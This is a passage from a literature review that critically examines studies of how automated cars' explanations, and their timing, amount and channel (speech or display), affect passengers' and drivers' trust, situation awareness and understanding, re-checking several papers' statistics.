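Researchers use "how", "what" and "why" inconsistently. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) call "Car is braking" a "how" message, while Omeiza calls a statement of the action a "what" explanation. The "why" message in Koo's experiment was "Obstacle ahead", which describes only what the car has perceived. The driver has to infer that the obstacle is the reason for the braking. Two studies that both support "why" explanations may therefore have tested quite different messages.

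*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) matches some of these questions to Endsley's three levels of awareness. In this framework, perception is knowing what the car decided, comprehension is knowing why, and projection is knowing what it would do if the scene changed. This is a useful way to organise explanations, but it describes awareness of the car rather than of the traffic. A driver could know that the car is braking, and why, without having noticed the cyclist alongside, and would then be poorly prepared to take over.

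### Announcing the action or giving the reason

Koo's experiment is probably the best-known comparison of telling drivers what the car is doing with telling them why. In it, 64 university students aged 18 to 27 drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator at Stanford for about half an hour. They did the driving themselves, but the car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. This kind of emergency braking does not raise a car above SAE Level 0, so the participants were drivers throughout.

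About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead" and a third "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". The fourth group heard no message. Koo and colleagues compared the groups on six measures of driving: collisions, speeding, traffic light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and straying over the edge of the road.

Only road-edge excursions differed significantly. Drivers who heard just the action averaged 2.81 excursions, compared with 1.06 for those who also heard the reason. When the message did not mention braking, adding the reason made no difference.

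This is a curious result, because the automation never steered. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive and paid less attention even to steering. Other research makes this plausible, since the drivers in the Leeds experiment also acted late when automation was on. But the result could also be a coincidence. If the messages had no effect at all, six independent tests would still have a good chance of producing at least one result with p below 0.05:

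1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 26%.

The reported statistic for road-edge excursions, F(1,60) = 6.92, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011. A simple correction for six tests multiplies this by six, giving about 0.065, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The evidence on trust is also weaker than one might expect from the paper's subtitle, which refers to improving "driver understanding, trust, and performance". Drivers rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car, and the researchers combined the ratings into an index of "machine acceptance", which averaged 24.32 when the car gave a reason and 21.35 when it didn't. (The researchers describe the index as an average of ratings from 1 to 10, but these values must be totals, presumably out of 40.) Of the four words, only "reliable" comes close to trust in Lee and See's sense,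 since a driver could find a car intelligent and dominant without trusting it to stop for a pedestrian.

Koo and colleagues report that drivers who heard both the action and the reason felt worst, according to an index of anxiety, annoyance and frustration. They give p below 0.001, but their statistic, F(1,60) = 5.90, corresponds to a p of about 0.02. They also state that higher scores mean more positive feelings, yet the group they describe as least positive has the higher average, 15.57 against 11.75. The effect may well be real, but the evidence is modest, both for it and for the paper's main conclusion that hearing both was the safest and least pleasant option.

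Koo and colleagues suspect that "Car is braking" did badly because it left drivers unaware of the situation, and that the full message gave them too much to process. Both guesses are reasonable, but the study did not measure awareness, understanding or workload. Later papers sometimes cite these guesses as findings.

Omeiza tested understanding directly, in an online study with 101 people in the UK. *Why Not Explain?*, by Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues, had already reported the main results in 2021. Participants imagined being passengers in an automated car while they looked at 24 sequences of drawings in which it turned left or merged into a lane. Each of four groups read a different kind of caption. Everyone then answered 30 questions about similar scenes without captions, identifying who had broken a road rule, predicting the car's next action or choosing the statement that best fitted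 the scene.

| Explanation | Content in an ordinary scene | Quiz score (out of 30) | Rating of the explanations (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | The car's action | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| Why | The action, the circumstances and a road rule or sign | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | Why the car did not do something else, with a rule or sign | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | An action and its outcome | 15.5 | 3.25 |

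The "why not" group scored significantly higher than the "what" and "what if" groups. Even people who had read only a description of the action scored above the 7.5 points that guessing would give on average, so they had learned something or could work out some answers for themselves. The study cannot show which, because it had no group without explanations.

Omeiza and colleagues conclude that explanations with causes improved understanding, but they count "what if" as a causal explanation, and that group had the lowest score. The road rules more likely explain the difference, because only the "why" and "why not" captions referred to them. The study used invented road signs and made the cars drive on the right, so British participants could not rely on what they already knew, and a third of the questions were about who had broken a rule. The captions that taught the rules may simply have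 prepared people best for the quiz. A fairer comparison would have given every group the same rules and changed only how the captions explained the car's action.

Participants gave "why" explanations the highest ratings, but those who had read "why not" explanations scored best on the quiz. Across all participants, ratings correlated only weakly with quiz scores, and the correlation narrowly missed significance (rho = 0.19, p = 0.051). A designer who chose the explanation passengers liked best could therefore choose one that helps them less.

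### Explaining what the car perceives, understands and expects

Avetisyan and colleagues built their explanations around Endsley's three levels of awareness and tested awareness with a freeze-probe test. In one of the six scenes, the car stopped abruptly, and after a few seconds a pedestrian crossed behind a bus. The explanations for this scene were cumulative:

1. Perception: "Running pedestrian detected".
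2. Comprehension: the same message, plus "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street".
3. Projection: both messages, plus "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian".

Some groups read the text, others also heard it in a synthetic voice, and a control group had no explanations. People rated their trust after every scene and their workload once at the end.

The researchers summarise the size of each effect as eta squared:

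η² = variation between the groups ÷ total variation.

The kind of explanation accounted for about a quarter of the variation between people in awareness scores (η² = 0.253), which is a large effect, but only about 3% of the variation in trust (η² = 0.029).

These two numbers are not quite comparable because, judging by the degrees of freedom in the published statistics, the awareness analysis included the control group, while the trust analysis compared only the three kinds of explanation with one another. Awareness scores did not differ significantly between the three kinds, so the large effect on awareness comes almost entirely from having any explanation rather than none. The better evidence on trust is a separate comparison with the control group, in which only the comprehension explanation raised trust significantly (p = 0.011).

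The comprehension explanation also increased workload compared with the control condition. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people worked harder to interpret the scene and so trusted the car more. They think the projection message added little because people could already work out the risk from the pedestrian's intention to cross. But "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" is also alarming for a passenger to read. One of the six items on the trust scale is about whether the situation was risky, so this message could have lowered the score without changing anyone's opinion of the car.

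It is also questionable how much of the improvement in awareness came from understanding the traffic better. In the training scene, the correct answers to the three freeze-probe questions were "Pedestrian", "Pedestrian's intention to cross the street" and "AV's possibility to hit pedestrian". The three explanations for the bus scene used almost the same words.

If the test questions were similar, people could have taken the answers from the explanation. Someone who had seen only "Running pedestrian detected" would know the first answer and could easily guess the other two, because only one of the specific options for each question mentioned a pedestrian. This might be why all three explanations raised awareness scores by a similar amount. A perception message should not improve comprehension and projection much unless people can infer the rest from the road or from the multiple-choice options.

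A driver who knows about a pedestrian only from a message can still act on that knowledge, but the scores do not show whether people knew anything beyond the message. Researchers could test this by asking about something the explanation left out, such as a cyclist waiting on the other side of the road. People given explanations would score better on these questions too than people without them if the explanations helped them look at the whole scene, but might score worse if the text held their attention.

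The viewers also had nothing else to do during the videos, which lasted 30 to 45 seconds. The researchers suggest this is partly why the three kinds of explanation did not differ in their effects, since everyone could watch the road continuously.

### Telling the driver what to do

Viewers who got the comprehension message in Avetisyan's study had to decide for themselves what followed from the situation. A car can also tell the driver whether to act. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) tested such messages in a simulator at the University of Michigan with 30 people whose average age was about 26. Each person took three drives of about ten minutes on a highway at 70 mph.

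The simulated car kept its lane and speed and could brake in an emergency, but it could not steer around a stopped vehicle. Each drive included four stopped vehicles, two or three of them in the car's own lane. Participants meanwhile searched for the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. They earned a point for every search they completed and lost 15 points if they came within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes. The highest scorers won cash, so participants had a reason to look away from the road for as long as they dared, which a real Level 2 driver would not be allowed to do.

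One drive had no messages. On another, a voice announced "Stopped vehicle ahead" five seconds before the car reached the vehicle. On the third, the voice gave that message slightly earlier and followed it with either "No action needed" or "Take control now".

| | No message | "Stopped vehicle ahead" | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Self-rated awareness, total | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
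| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Time from the vehicle's appearance to takeover | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Distance from the vehicle when changing lanes | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

Petersen and colleagues relied on people's own ratings of their situational awareness, collected with the SART questionnaire. Only the version with an instruction raised the total score significantly. The researchers also call the three versions "no", "low" and "high" situational awareness, so readers can easily confuse the message people heard with the awareness they had.

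The awareness totals also appear to depart from the usual SART formula, which subtracts the demand on people's attention. The totals for the first two drives match the published components only without this subtraction. In the drive without any message, for example, understanding (4.3) and supply (3.6) add up to the published total of 7.9. The published supply for the third drive, 2.2, looks like a misprint for 4.2. With 4.2 and the usual formula, the three totals would be 5.1, 5.9 and 6.7. The version with an instruction would still score highest, but the paper does not include enough information to tell whether the differences would be significant.

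Both kinds of message raised trust and reduced the time people spent looking at the road. Petersen and colleagues treat the second effect as an advantage because it frees people to do other things, but at Level 2 it would be a hazard. The messages in the experiment were always correct, so a driver who relied on them never missed a stopped vehicle. A real system could fail to detect one while the driver was looking at the touchscreen.

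The researchers also interpret a later takeover as a sign of trust. When people heard the instruction "Take control now", they took control 9.9 seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared and changed lanes 85 metres from it. When they heard only "Stopped vehicle ahead", they took control after 8.0 seconds and changed lanes at 130 metres. But the instruction came about nine seconds after the vehicle appeared, so people may have been waiting for permission to act. That would show reliance on the instruction, and their safety margin was smaller than with the less informative message. Neither version differed significantly from no message on these two measures.

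The car can also tell people what comes next by describing its own plan. In a 2021 study of Level 3 takeovers, cited by Avetisyan and colleagues, Du and others compared messages that gave the car's next action, the reason for the takeover request, or both. People found the system easier to use and more useful when the message included the next action, with or without the reason. These are opinions, so they do not show whether people took over more safely.

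### How risky the situation feels

How much an explanation helps may depend on how much risk people perceive. In 2020, Ha, Kim, Seo and Lee compared no explanations, simple explanations and explanations based on attribution theory, a psychological theory of how people explain events. According to Avetisyan and colleagues, the attributional explanations produced the most trust when people perceived little risk.

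This may be because people who feel safe can consider whether the car's behaviour makes sense, while people who feel endangered judge the car mainly by the danger. They may be right to do so, since a clear explanation of why a car came too close to a cyclist is not a good reason to trust it more.

In Omeiza's quiz, the kind of explanation made a significant difference to scores on emergency and collision scenes, but not on ordinary scenes or near misses. Emergencies may have produced the largest differences because emergency vehicles were allowed to break the usual rules, which people could not easily guess from the drawings. These results are compatible with those of Ha and colleagues, although they seem to point in the opposite direction, because Ha and colleagues measured trust and Omeiza measured understanding. An explanation can be most informative in the situations where it gives people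 the least reason to trust the car.

*Trusting Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes two large online studies of simulated drives that varied both the explanation and how the car presented it. The researchers found that specific explanations, which took account of the risk and what the car planned to do, could reduce discomfort and help people understand a manoeuvre. They set out to assess trust, but less discomfort does not necessarily mean more trust. A passenger may feel calmer because the car has announced that it is about to brake hard, and still doubt that it will stop in time. The added comfort is still a benefit for people who cannot intervene.

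The researchers also developed a statistical method to choose the explanation that best suits a driving situation and a group of users. If the value of an explanation depends on risk, this makes more sense than using one template for every event. But it requires the car to estimate how risky people will find the situation, which may differ from the actual risk.

### Answering people's own questions

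A fixed message may not address what a passenger wants to know. Atakishiyev and colleagues therefore propose a car that answers questions in conversation, and they tested one part of the idea with 20 students and employees in an online questionnaire. They took five scenes from recordings of real drives and asked LLaVA, a language-and-vision model, why the car was acting as it was. They also asked it misleading questions. In one scene, the car was driving straight on at a green light where a sign prohibited right turns. When the researchers asked why the car was turning right, the model answered that it was turning right because the light was green.

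Participants judged whether each answer was correct. Across the five scenes, they accepted 78 of 100 answers to ordinary questions and rejected 97 of 100 answers to misleading ones. Atakishiyev and colleagues conclude that people find it easier to spot an incorrect answer than to confirm a correct one. But the questionnaire made incorrect answers particularly easy to spot because it stated what the car was actually doing. Participants who saw the label "go straight" next to an answer about a right turn did not need to examine the scene. The researchers mention that a passenger with poor eyesight might ask a misleading question by mistake, but that passenger would have no label to check the answer against.

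Afterwards, 17 of the 20 participants said incorrect answers would make them feel less safe, and 14 said they would feel less comfortable. The researchers tested both numbers against a benchmark of 60%, which they took from the lowest rate at which participants had accepted an ordinary answer. That rate is unrelated to how many people would feel less safe, so the significance tests are not very informative.

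More importantly, the participants were predicting how they would feel in a car that none of them had ridden in. Despite the paper's title, the study measured neither trust nor awareness. The researchers chose all the questions in advance, so the study also could not show whether a conversation helps people follow the traffic. The model had not driven the car, so even its correct answers were plausible explanations rather than faithful accounts of what caused the car's actions.

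### Whether better awareness leads to more trust

The most consistent result is that announcing only the action works poorly. "Car is braking" did badly in Koo's simulator, and Omeiza's participants rated the "what" explanations lowest. Avetisyan and Petersen did not test an action on its own, so this result comes from two quite different studies, each with problems. It is also unsurprising, because people can usually feel that a car is braking.

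The findings on trust are mixed. Trust scores rose with both of Petersen's messages but with only one of Avetisyan's three explanations. In the virtual-reality experiment reported in *Talking Cars, Doubtful Users*, Lukanov, Vidal and colleagues found that a car that spoke about its important traffic decisions increased people's trust and made them think it more useful, although not every measure improved.

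In Omeiza's study, most trust ratings fell after people saw the scenes and explanations, and the change did not differ significantly between the four groups. Part of the fall may come from a change in wording. Before the scenes, people rated whether they "currently have confidence" in automated vehicles, and afterwards whether they had "increased confidence", which is harder to agree with. Some scenes also showed collisions, so lower trust could have been appropriate. None of these studies established how much trust in the car was warranted.

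Several of the researchers nevertheless expect explanations to work by way of awareness: the explanation improves awareness of the situation, and people then trust the car more because they can see that it is acting sensibly. To test this path, researchers can estimate two quantities and multiply them:

effect through awareness = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is how much the explanation raises awareness and *b* is how much trust rises with each additional point of awareness among people who received the same explanation. In an invented example, an explanation raises awareness by 4 points out of 18, and each point goes with 0.05 more trust on a seven-point scale. Awareness then accounts for an increase in trust of 0.20. If trust rose by 0.50 in total, the other 0.30 must have come about in some other way, for example because a talking car seems more competent.

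None of these studies reports such an analysis. In a similar-sounding analysis, Petersen and colleagues found that the link between trust and performance on the touchscreen task depended on the message. People with more trust in the car completed more searches when they also received instructions, but trust made little difference on the other drives. This shows when trust helped with the touchscreen task, but not what produced the trust. The analysis also used the version of the message in place of people's awareness scores.

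The available results don't fit very well with the idea that awareness is the main source of trust, because the two did not clearly rise together. In Avetisyan's study, all three explanations raised awareness by similar amounts, but only one clearly raised trust. In Petersen's, both messages raised trust, but only one clearly raised self-rated awareness. This is not conclusive, because an effect can exist without reaching significance, particularly with 30 participants.

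Omeiza came closest to estimating *b*, by checking whether people who did better on the quiz also gained more trust. The correlation was practically zero (0.037), and with 101 participants, a strong relationship would almost certainly have shown up. However, the quiz measured understanding of the car's behaviour and the road rules, not awareness of live traffic. People who understood a collision would also have had good reason to trust the car less.

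Even a positive *a* × *b* would not prove that awareness raises trust, because attentive people might both notice more and like the car more. A stronger test would change awareness without changing the car's explanations. Researchers could interrupt one group's reading ten seconds before an event and let another group keep reading, giving neither group an explanation. If the car drove well and the interrupted group both noticed more and trusted it more, awareness would be a likely cause. If that group noticed more but did not trust the car more, designers would need another reason to expect better awareness to lead to trust.

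## Timing, amount and channel of explanations

Designers have to decide when an automated car should explain its actions, how much information it should give, and whether it should use speech or a display. Even a well-worded explanation can come too late, interrupt a film or tell passengers something they can already see. The best evidence on timing suggests that passengers trust a car more if it explains an unusual manoeuvre beforehand. Passengers also don't want it to comment on everything. There is less evidence on amount and channel, and very little on drivers who may have to intervene.

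### Before or after the manoeuvre

*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations before and after the car acted. In a driving simulator at the University of Michigan, 32 people with an average age of about 27 each took four drives of six to eight minutes. They sat in the driver's seat, but the simulated car was at Level 4, and the researchers told them that they could not take control and did not have to watch the road. On each drive, the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing its route. There were four versions:

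- The car gave no explanation.
- It gave a spoken explanation seven seconds before acting, such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- It gave the explanation within a second after acting, such as "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- It explained what it intended to do and then asked for permission, as in "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?" If the person refused, the car did not do it.

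After each drive, people rated their trust in the car and how well words such as "smart" and "dependable" described it, which the researchers call preference. At the end, they ranked the four versions by trust. The early explanation without a request for permission did best in the ratings:

| Early explanation compared with | Trust rating | Trust ranking | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | p = 0.013 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.013 |
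| Explanation afterwards | p = 0.018 | p < 0.001 | not reported |
| Request for permission | p = 0.04 | p = 0.308 | p = 0.031 |

Trust averaged 5.64 out of 7 across all drives. The paper shows the averages for each version only in charts, so the exact size of the differences is unclear. When the researchers combined the results for early and late explanations, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation (p = 0.482).

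Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.666 and p = 0.09). Both were low, averaging 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7 for anxiety and 3.50 out of 20 for workload, so neither could have decreased much. The experiment did not measure awareness.

Du and colleagues' results for trust and preference are not fully independent. Both questionnaires asked about reliability and dependability, and their scores were strongly correlated (0.78). Du and colleagues also conclude that people preferred early explanations to late ones, but don't report a test of that comparison.

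The version of the car that asked for permission did not get higher trust ratings, perhaps because it seemed less capable. People rated it as less intelligent than the version that explained its action and went ahead (p = 0.041), but they ranked the two about equally for trust. For the ranking, they were asked how much they trusted the car "based on how it provided information", so they may have been judging its communication style more than its driving.

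Differences in the events people experienced may also explain the advantage of early explanations. According to the paper's list of events, each version of the drive had its own set. The drive with late explanations included a truck that stopped abruptly, while the drive with early ones included an oversized vehicle that the car followed until it turned off. People may have trusted the car less after the truck, whatever the explanation. A fairer test would rotate the same events through all four versions.

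The early explanation in Du's experiment also combined a reason with seven seconds' notice. In Wiehr's study of takeover requests, people valued early notice about equally with and without a reason. Repeating Du's experiment with a car that announced only "Slowing down soon" would show whether passengers need the reason or just the warning.

As with takeover requests, the car can explain a manoeuvre early only if it can predict the need for it. The events in Du's study were scripted, so the simulated car could always announce its action in time.

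### Which events need an explanation

A car that explained every manoeuvre in advance would talk for much of a city trip. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) investigated which manoeuvres people want explained. They asked 18 people, mostly students, to watch 38 short clips of real drives online and imagine being passengers. The clips contained no explanations, and after each one participants rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation would be.

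The average rating for a clip ranged from 2.27 to 8.22, so people thought some events needed an explanation much more than others. Ratings were somewhat higher for near crashes (correlation of 0.18), lane changes and merging (0.12) and slowing down (0.11). They were almost unrelated to whether the clip featured pedestrians (0.02) or a stop sign (0.01). Shen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people want an explanation when something unexpected happens, not just whenever the car slows down.

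This is plausible, but the correlations are weak. With a correlation of 0.18, whether a clip showed a near crash accounted for only about 3% (0.18²) of the variation in ratings. Much of the rest was disagreement between people, whose ratings of the same clip had an average standard deviation of almost three points. Participants classed as aggressive drivers, for example because they usually drove well above the speed limit, gave ratings 18% lower than the cautious drivers did.

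Shen and colleagues also report that people agree more about emergencies than about ordinary driving. They base this on two clips. People disagreed most about a clip in which a car gradually sped up and least about one in which it braked suddenly. The same pattern could arise because ratings near the top of a scale have less room to vary.

The group then tried to automate the decision. Five students marked the moment in each of 1,103 clips when a passenger would need an explanation and scored how necessary it was. A neural network learned to predict this need from four seconds of video and the car's acceleration. The car would then follow a simple rule:

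explain if predicted need > the passenger's threshold.

A cautious passenger would have a lower threshold and hear more explanations. The researchers did not work out how to set the threshold for each person, and the network's predictions were poor. Given a random pair of moments, one that needed an explanation and one that didn't, the best version scored the first higher about 68% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

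People also ranked four wordings for each clip, such as "I'll slow down" and "The car will slow down because the traffic light is broken." Preferences differed significantly between wordings in only 16 of the 38 clips, and the researchers found nothing those clips had in common.

As for trust, Shen and colleagues asked people where they would sit in an automated car with and without explanations. Among those who would change seats if the car gave explanations, 83.3% gave feeling more relaxed as the reason. The study had 18 participants, so this could be as few as five of six people, and none of the participants heard an explanation during the study.

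### Speaking at once, later or not at all

Participants in Shen's study watched the clips with only minor distractions. A real passenger may be busy with something else, and the best time to explain an event may then be after it. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested this in *When2Talk* with 41 people aged 19 to 30, who rode as passengers in a simulated Level 4 car. They wore a virtual-reality headset in which they could see their own phone and hands.

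Every participant heard two versions of the car's voice. One spoke about every event immediately. The other spoke immediately, after 20 seconds or not at all, depending on the importance of the event and what the passenger was doing. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance, so the experiment did not test software that makes them automatically. The table gives average ratings out of 7, first for the immediate version and then for the selective one.

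| Event and passenger's activity | Selective version | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle, phone task with pauses | At once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time, phone task with pauses | 20 s later | 4.17 / 5.20 | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point, video on phone | 20 s later | 4.05 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
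| Mild slowdown, video on phone | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone, watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |

When messages were delayed, people found them more appropriate, less interrupting and still about as useful. One participant was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely."

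Silence was almost bound to be rated less interruptive and less useful than a message, so the ratings of appropriateness are more informative. Silence was rated clearly more appropriate for the mild slowdown but made no significant difference for the pedestrian or the work zone.

The emergency vehicle is a useful check because both versions gave the same message at the same time. People still found it slightly more interrupting in the selective version (p = 0.036), perhaps because a message stands out more when the car is usually quiet. But the difference was only about half a point, compared with about 1.5 to 2.3 points for the other events, so this effect is unlikely to explain the benefit of waiting.

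Average trust in the car's decision to speak or stay silent, as opposed to trust in its driving, was practically the same with both versions, at 4.95 and 4.96. However, people who had trusted automated vehicles more before the experiment tended to favour the selective version, with a correlation of 0.72 for trust and 0.79 for appropriateness. People with less initial trust were more inclined to want the car to speak. Some explained that a message confirmed the car had noticed the event. A new passenger might therefore want more explanations than someone who takes the same robotaxi every morning, although the experiment did not follow anyone long enough to test this.

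Eye tracking also showed that during the two events people watched through the windshield, their pupils widened more when the car said nothing. This can be a sign of mental effort, so passengers may have worked harder to understand the stop even though they felt less interrupted. It can also be a sign of alertness, which is not necessarily bad.

Hamid and colleagues used only one event for each combination of importance and passenger activity. The pedestrian, for example, always crossed while the passenger was watching the road, so they cannot say whether silence would suit a passenger who was watching a video and felt the car stop without having seen the pedestrian. They also did not measure awareness.

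### How much to show, and how often

A display could give passengers the confirmation they miss when the car is silent, without interrupting them. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested mixed-reality displays with passengers in real vehicles on real roads. The displays showed the car's perception, its attention or both, either all the time or only in risky situations.

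Showing passengers what the car perceived improved their trust, awareness, sense of safety and ratings of usability without adding mental effort, even though it did not explain why the car acted as it did. The passengers were in real traffic, so this result is valuable support for the simulator studies of perception displays. However, the awareness result is not equivalent to the one from Munich, because a freeze-probe test is impossible on the road.

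Kim and colleagues also conclude that an estimate of traffic risk could control when explanations appear, particularly when passengers feel overwhelmed. This would reduce clutter, but a display that appears only when the car estimates a high risk would stay blank when the car fails to detect a danger. With a permanent display, an attentive passenger could at least notice that a cyclist has no outline.

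*Information vs situation* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) varied the amount of information in an online study with 206 licensed drivers aged 20 to 73. Participants imagined being the driver of an automated car while looking at still images and reading what was happening. One group saw only a navigation display and the car's speed. The other also saw the action the car recommended and everything it was processing, such as nearby objects and the traffic rules in force.

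All participants went through two stories, each with three scenes. In one, another vehicle cut in dangerously on a highway and the car braked hard. In the other, the car slowed to 20 km/h in a quiet suburb for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind some trees.

The researchers measured the effect of the extra information with the rank-biserial correlation. For one randomly chosen person from each group, it is

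*r* = P(person with more information gave the higher rating) − P(person with less information gave the higher rating).

An *r* of 0 means neither group tended to give higher ratings, and 1 means everyone with more information gave higher ratings than everyone with less. When the car slowed down in the suburb, *r* was 0.21 for trust and 0.28 for comfort, which are fairly small effects. Once the school was visible, the two groups no longer differed significantly, presumably because people could now see the reason. On the highway, more information raised trust both when the other vehicle cut in (0.20) and after the car had braked (0.16), even though the danger was easy to see.

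The road situation affected comfort and trust more than the display did. People were much less comfortable on the highway than in the suburb, and their trust fell on the highway even though the car avoided a crash. Extra information reduced this drop in trust but did not prevent it.

More information also had little effect on what people said they would do, which ranged from checking their phone to taking over. It made a significant difference in only one of the six scenes, when the car slowed down in the suburb. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) analysed how people moved between relying on the car, watching the road and taking over. The amount of information had no significant overall effect on these changes, either on the highway (p = 0.326) or in the suburb (p = 0.593). This second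 paper appears to use the same 206 people, so it is not independent confirmation.

These choices were hypothetical, since participants had no car to take over. The study also can't show how much information is enough, because the fuller display added different kinds of facts as well as more of them. A single line about the speed limit near the school might have worked as well as the whole list. Before the experiment, Tanevska and colleagues held a small design workshop, where some people wanted to see everything at all times and others wanted the car to communicate only in an emergency.

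They also cite three earlier studies with differing results. In a simulator study by Mackay and others, people rated an automated car as safe and trustworthy whether it gave feedback only about surrounding vehicles or also about its own decisions. Morra and others found that a complete picture of the surroundings made a virtual-reality ride less stressful, although it took more mental effort to follow. Ha and colleagues found that fuller explanations produced the most trust when people perceived little risk but the least when they perceived a high risk. At high perceived risk, trust was highest with no explanation.

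Ha's result conflicts with the intuitive rule that a car should explain more as the danger increases. Passengers may want an explanation of a frightening event and still trust the car less after hearing it, because the explanation confirms how close they came to a crash. If so, the lower trust may be justified, and withholding the explanation to keep trust high would be a mistake.

### Speech and displays

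The amount of information people can take in also depends on how it reaches them. A message on a central screen makes someone watching the road look away, while a spoken one does not. Someone reading can hear speech without looking up, but will struggle to follow the voice and the text at once. During a phone call, speech also competes with the other person's voice. A silent symbol would intrude less, but the passenger might never see it.

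Hamid and colleagues mention that speech does not require people to look at or touch anything, but that researchers have measured distraction caused by voice systems in cars. Speech is also temporary, so a passenger who misses the first half of a sentence cannot go back to it, whereas text can stay on a screen until they look up.

The two channels also suit different information. An outline on the windshield immediately shows which cyclist the car has detected. Spoken at 150 words a minute, "the cyclist between the parked van and the crossing" takes over three seconds, and the listener still has to find the cyclist. But an outline can't easily express a reason or a condition, such as "The bridge is closed, so the trip will take ten minutes longer."

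*Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024) divided these jobs between the channels in a similar way, but to teach people to drive on a racetrack. The 41 participants had at least five years of ordinary driving experience but were new to racing. In a simulator that moved like a real car, they drove the track, watched the car drive itself while an automated coach gave explanations, and then drove again.

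The coach taught them the racing line, the path that gets a car around the track fastest. There were four groups of ten or eleven people:

1. no explanation
2. spoken directions, such as "Move the car to the left edge of the track"
3. the same directions with spoken reasons, for example that moving left widens the next turn and so preserves momentum
4. a green line on the track in place of the spoken directions, with the same spoken reasons.

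The third and fourth groups received the same kinds of information through different channels, so they provide the comparison between channels. The main measure was how closely people followed the racing line when they drove themselves. Kaufman and colleagues found that both the type of information and the channel affected how well people learned, which they attribute to where the explanations directed people's attention, how much uncertainty they removed and whether they overloaded people. They recommend short explanations through the channel that suits the information. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) adds that explanations should also suit the learner's goals and mental limits.

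This advice is sensible, but the experiment provides little evidence about which channel works best for passengers. A learner has to remember the directions and carry them out, while a passenger only needs to understand what the car is doing. The learners also listened while the car drove and had no other task, which the researchers expected to prevent overload. Speech would probably have been more of a burden if they had been driving or reading at the same time. Even for drivers, Kaufman and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed, with some studies favouring displays and others favouring sound.

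### What a car might explain on one ride

Suppose a passenger is reading on their phone during a 20-minute robotaxi ride. The car makes eight ordinary stops, at traffic lights and in queues. It brakes sharply once when a cyclist pulls out from between parked vans. Later, it waits three minutes behind a lorry unloading in a narrow street. If the car explained every event aloud, the passenger would hear ten messages, an average of one every two minutes.

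The evidence tentatively suggests that cars should stay silent about ordinary stops. Hamid's participants found it more appropriate for the car to stay quiet about a mild slowdown while they watched a video. Shen's study is inconclusive, because clips with a stop sign got about the same ratings as other clips. A passenger who distrusts automated cars may still want confirmation that the car has seen the traffic light. A display of what the car perceives could provide this without interrupting, and Kim's results on real roads are encouraging. But none of these studies compared silent cars with and without such a display, so it is uncertain whether it would satisfy these passengers.

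Sudden braking is harder to explain in time. People seem to want explanations most in emergencies, but Du's results favour explanations given seven seconds before the car acts. The car may detect a cyclist less than a second before it has to brake, which leaves time for about two words at an ordinary speaking rate. It could show an outline around the cyclist immediately, but a passenger looking at a phone may miss it.

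The car could instead say "A cyclist pulled out" just after braking. Late explanations did not clearly raise trust in Du's experiment, but they might still help a startled passenger understand what happened. The experiment did not measure understanding, and it tested late explanations for lane changes and a new route, not emergency braking. There is also no good evidence on whether the passenger would prefer to hear the reason immediately or after a few seconds to recover.

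During the long wait, the passenger can look up and see the lorry, but can't tell whether the car will wait or turn back. The results for the blocked drop-off point and the later arrival time support delaying the explanation briefly, ideally until the passenger pauses in their reading. The car could then say, "Waiting for a lorry to unload. Arrival is now 10:25." None of these experiments tested how often to repeat or update such a message, or whether a passenger would rather read it on the screen.

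The selective car would therefore speak twice instead of ten times. This applies only to passengers, because a Level 2 driver would need to know at each queue whether the car was going to brake, early enough to step in if it wasn't. The driver could not tell this from silence, and an explanation after the stop would come too late. A spoken message before every stop might not be safe either, because the driver could come to rely on it.

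## Wrong explanations and appropriate trust

Most experiments on explanations in automated cars use correct explanations and a car that drives well. If people trust such a car more, their trust has probably become more appropriate. But these experiments cannot show whether explanations also help people doubt a car that is about to fail. A few studies with wrong explanations or a failing car suggest that people notice wrong explanations and lose some confidence in the car, even when it drives perfectly. This makes their trust more appropriate only if the explanations tend to be wrong when the car drives badly, which the studies did not test.

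### Four combinations of action and explanation

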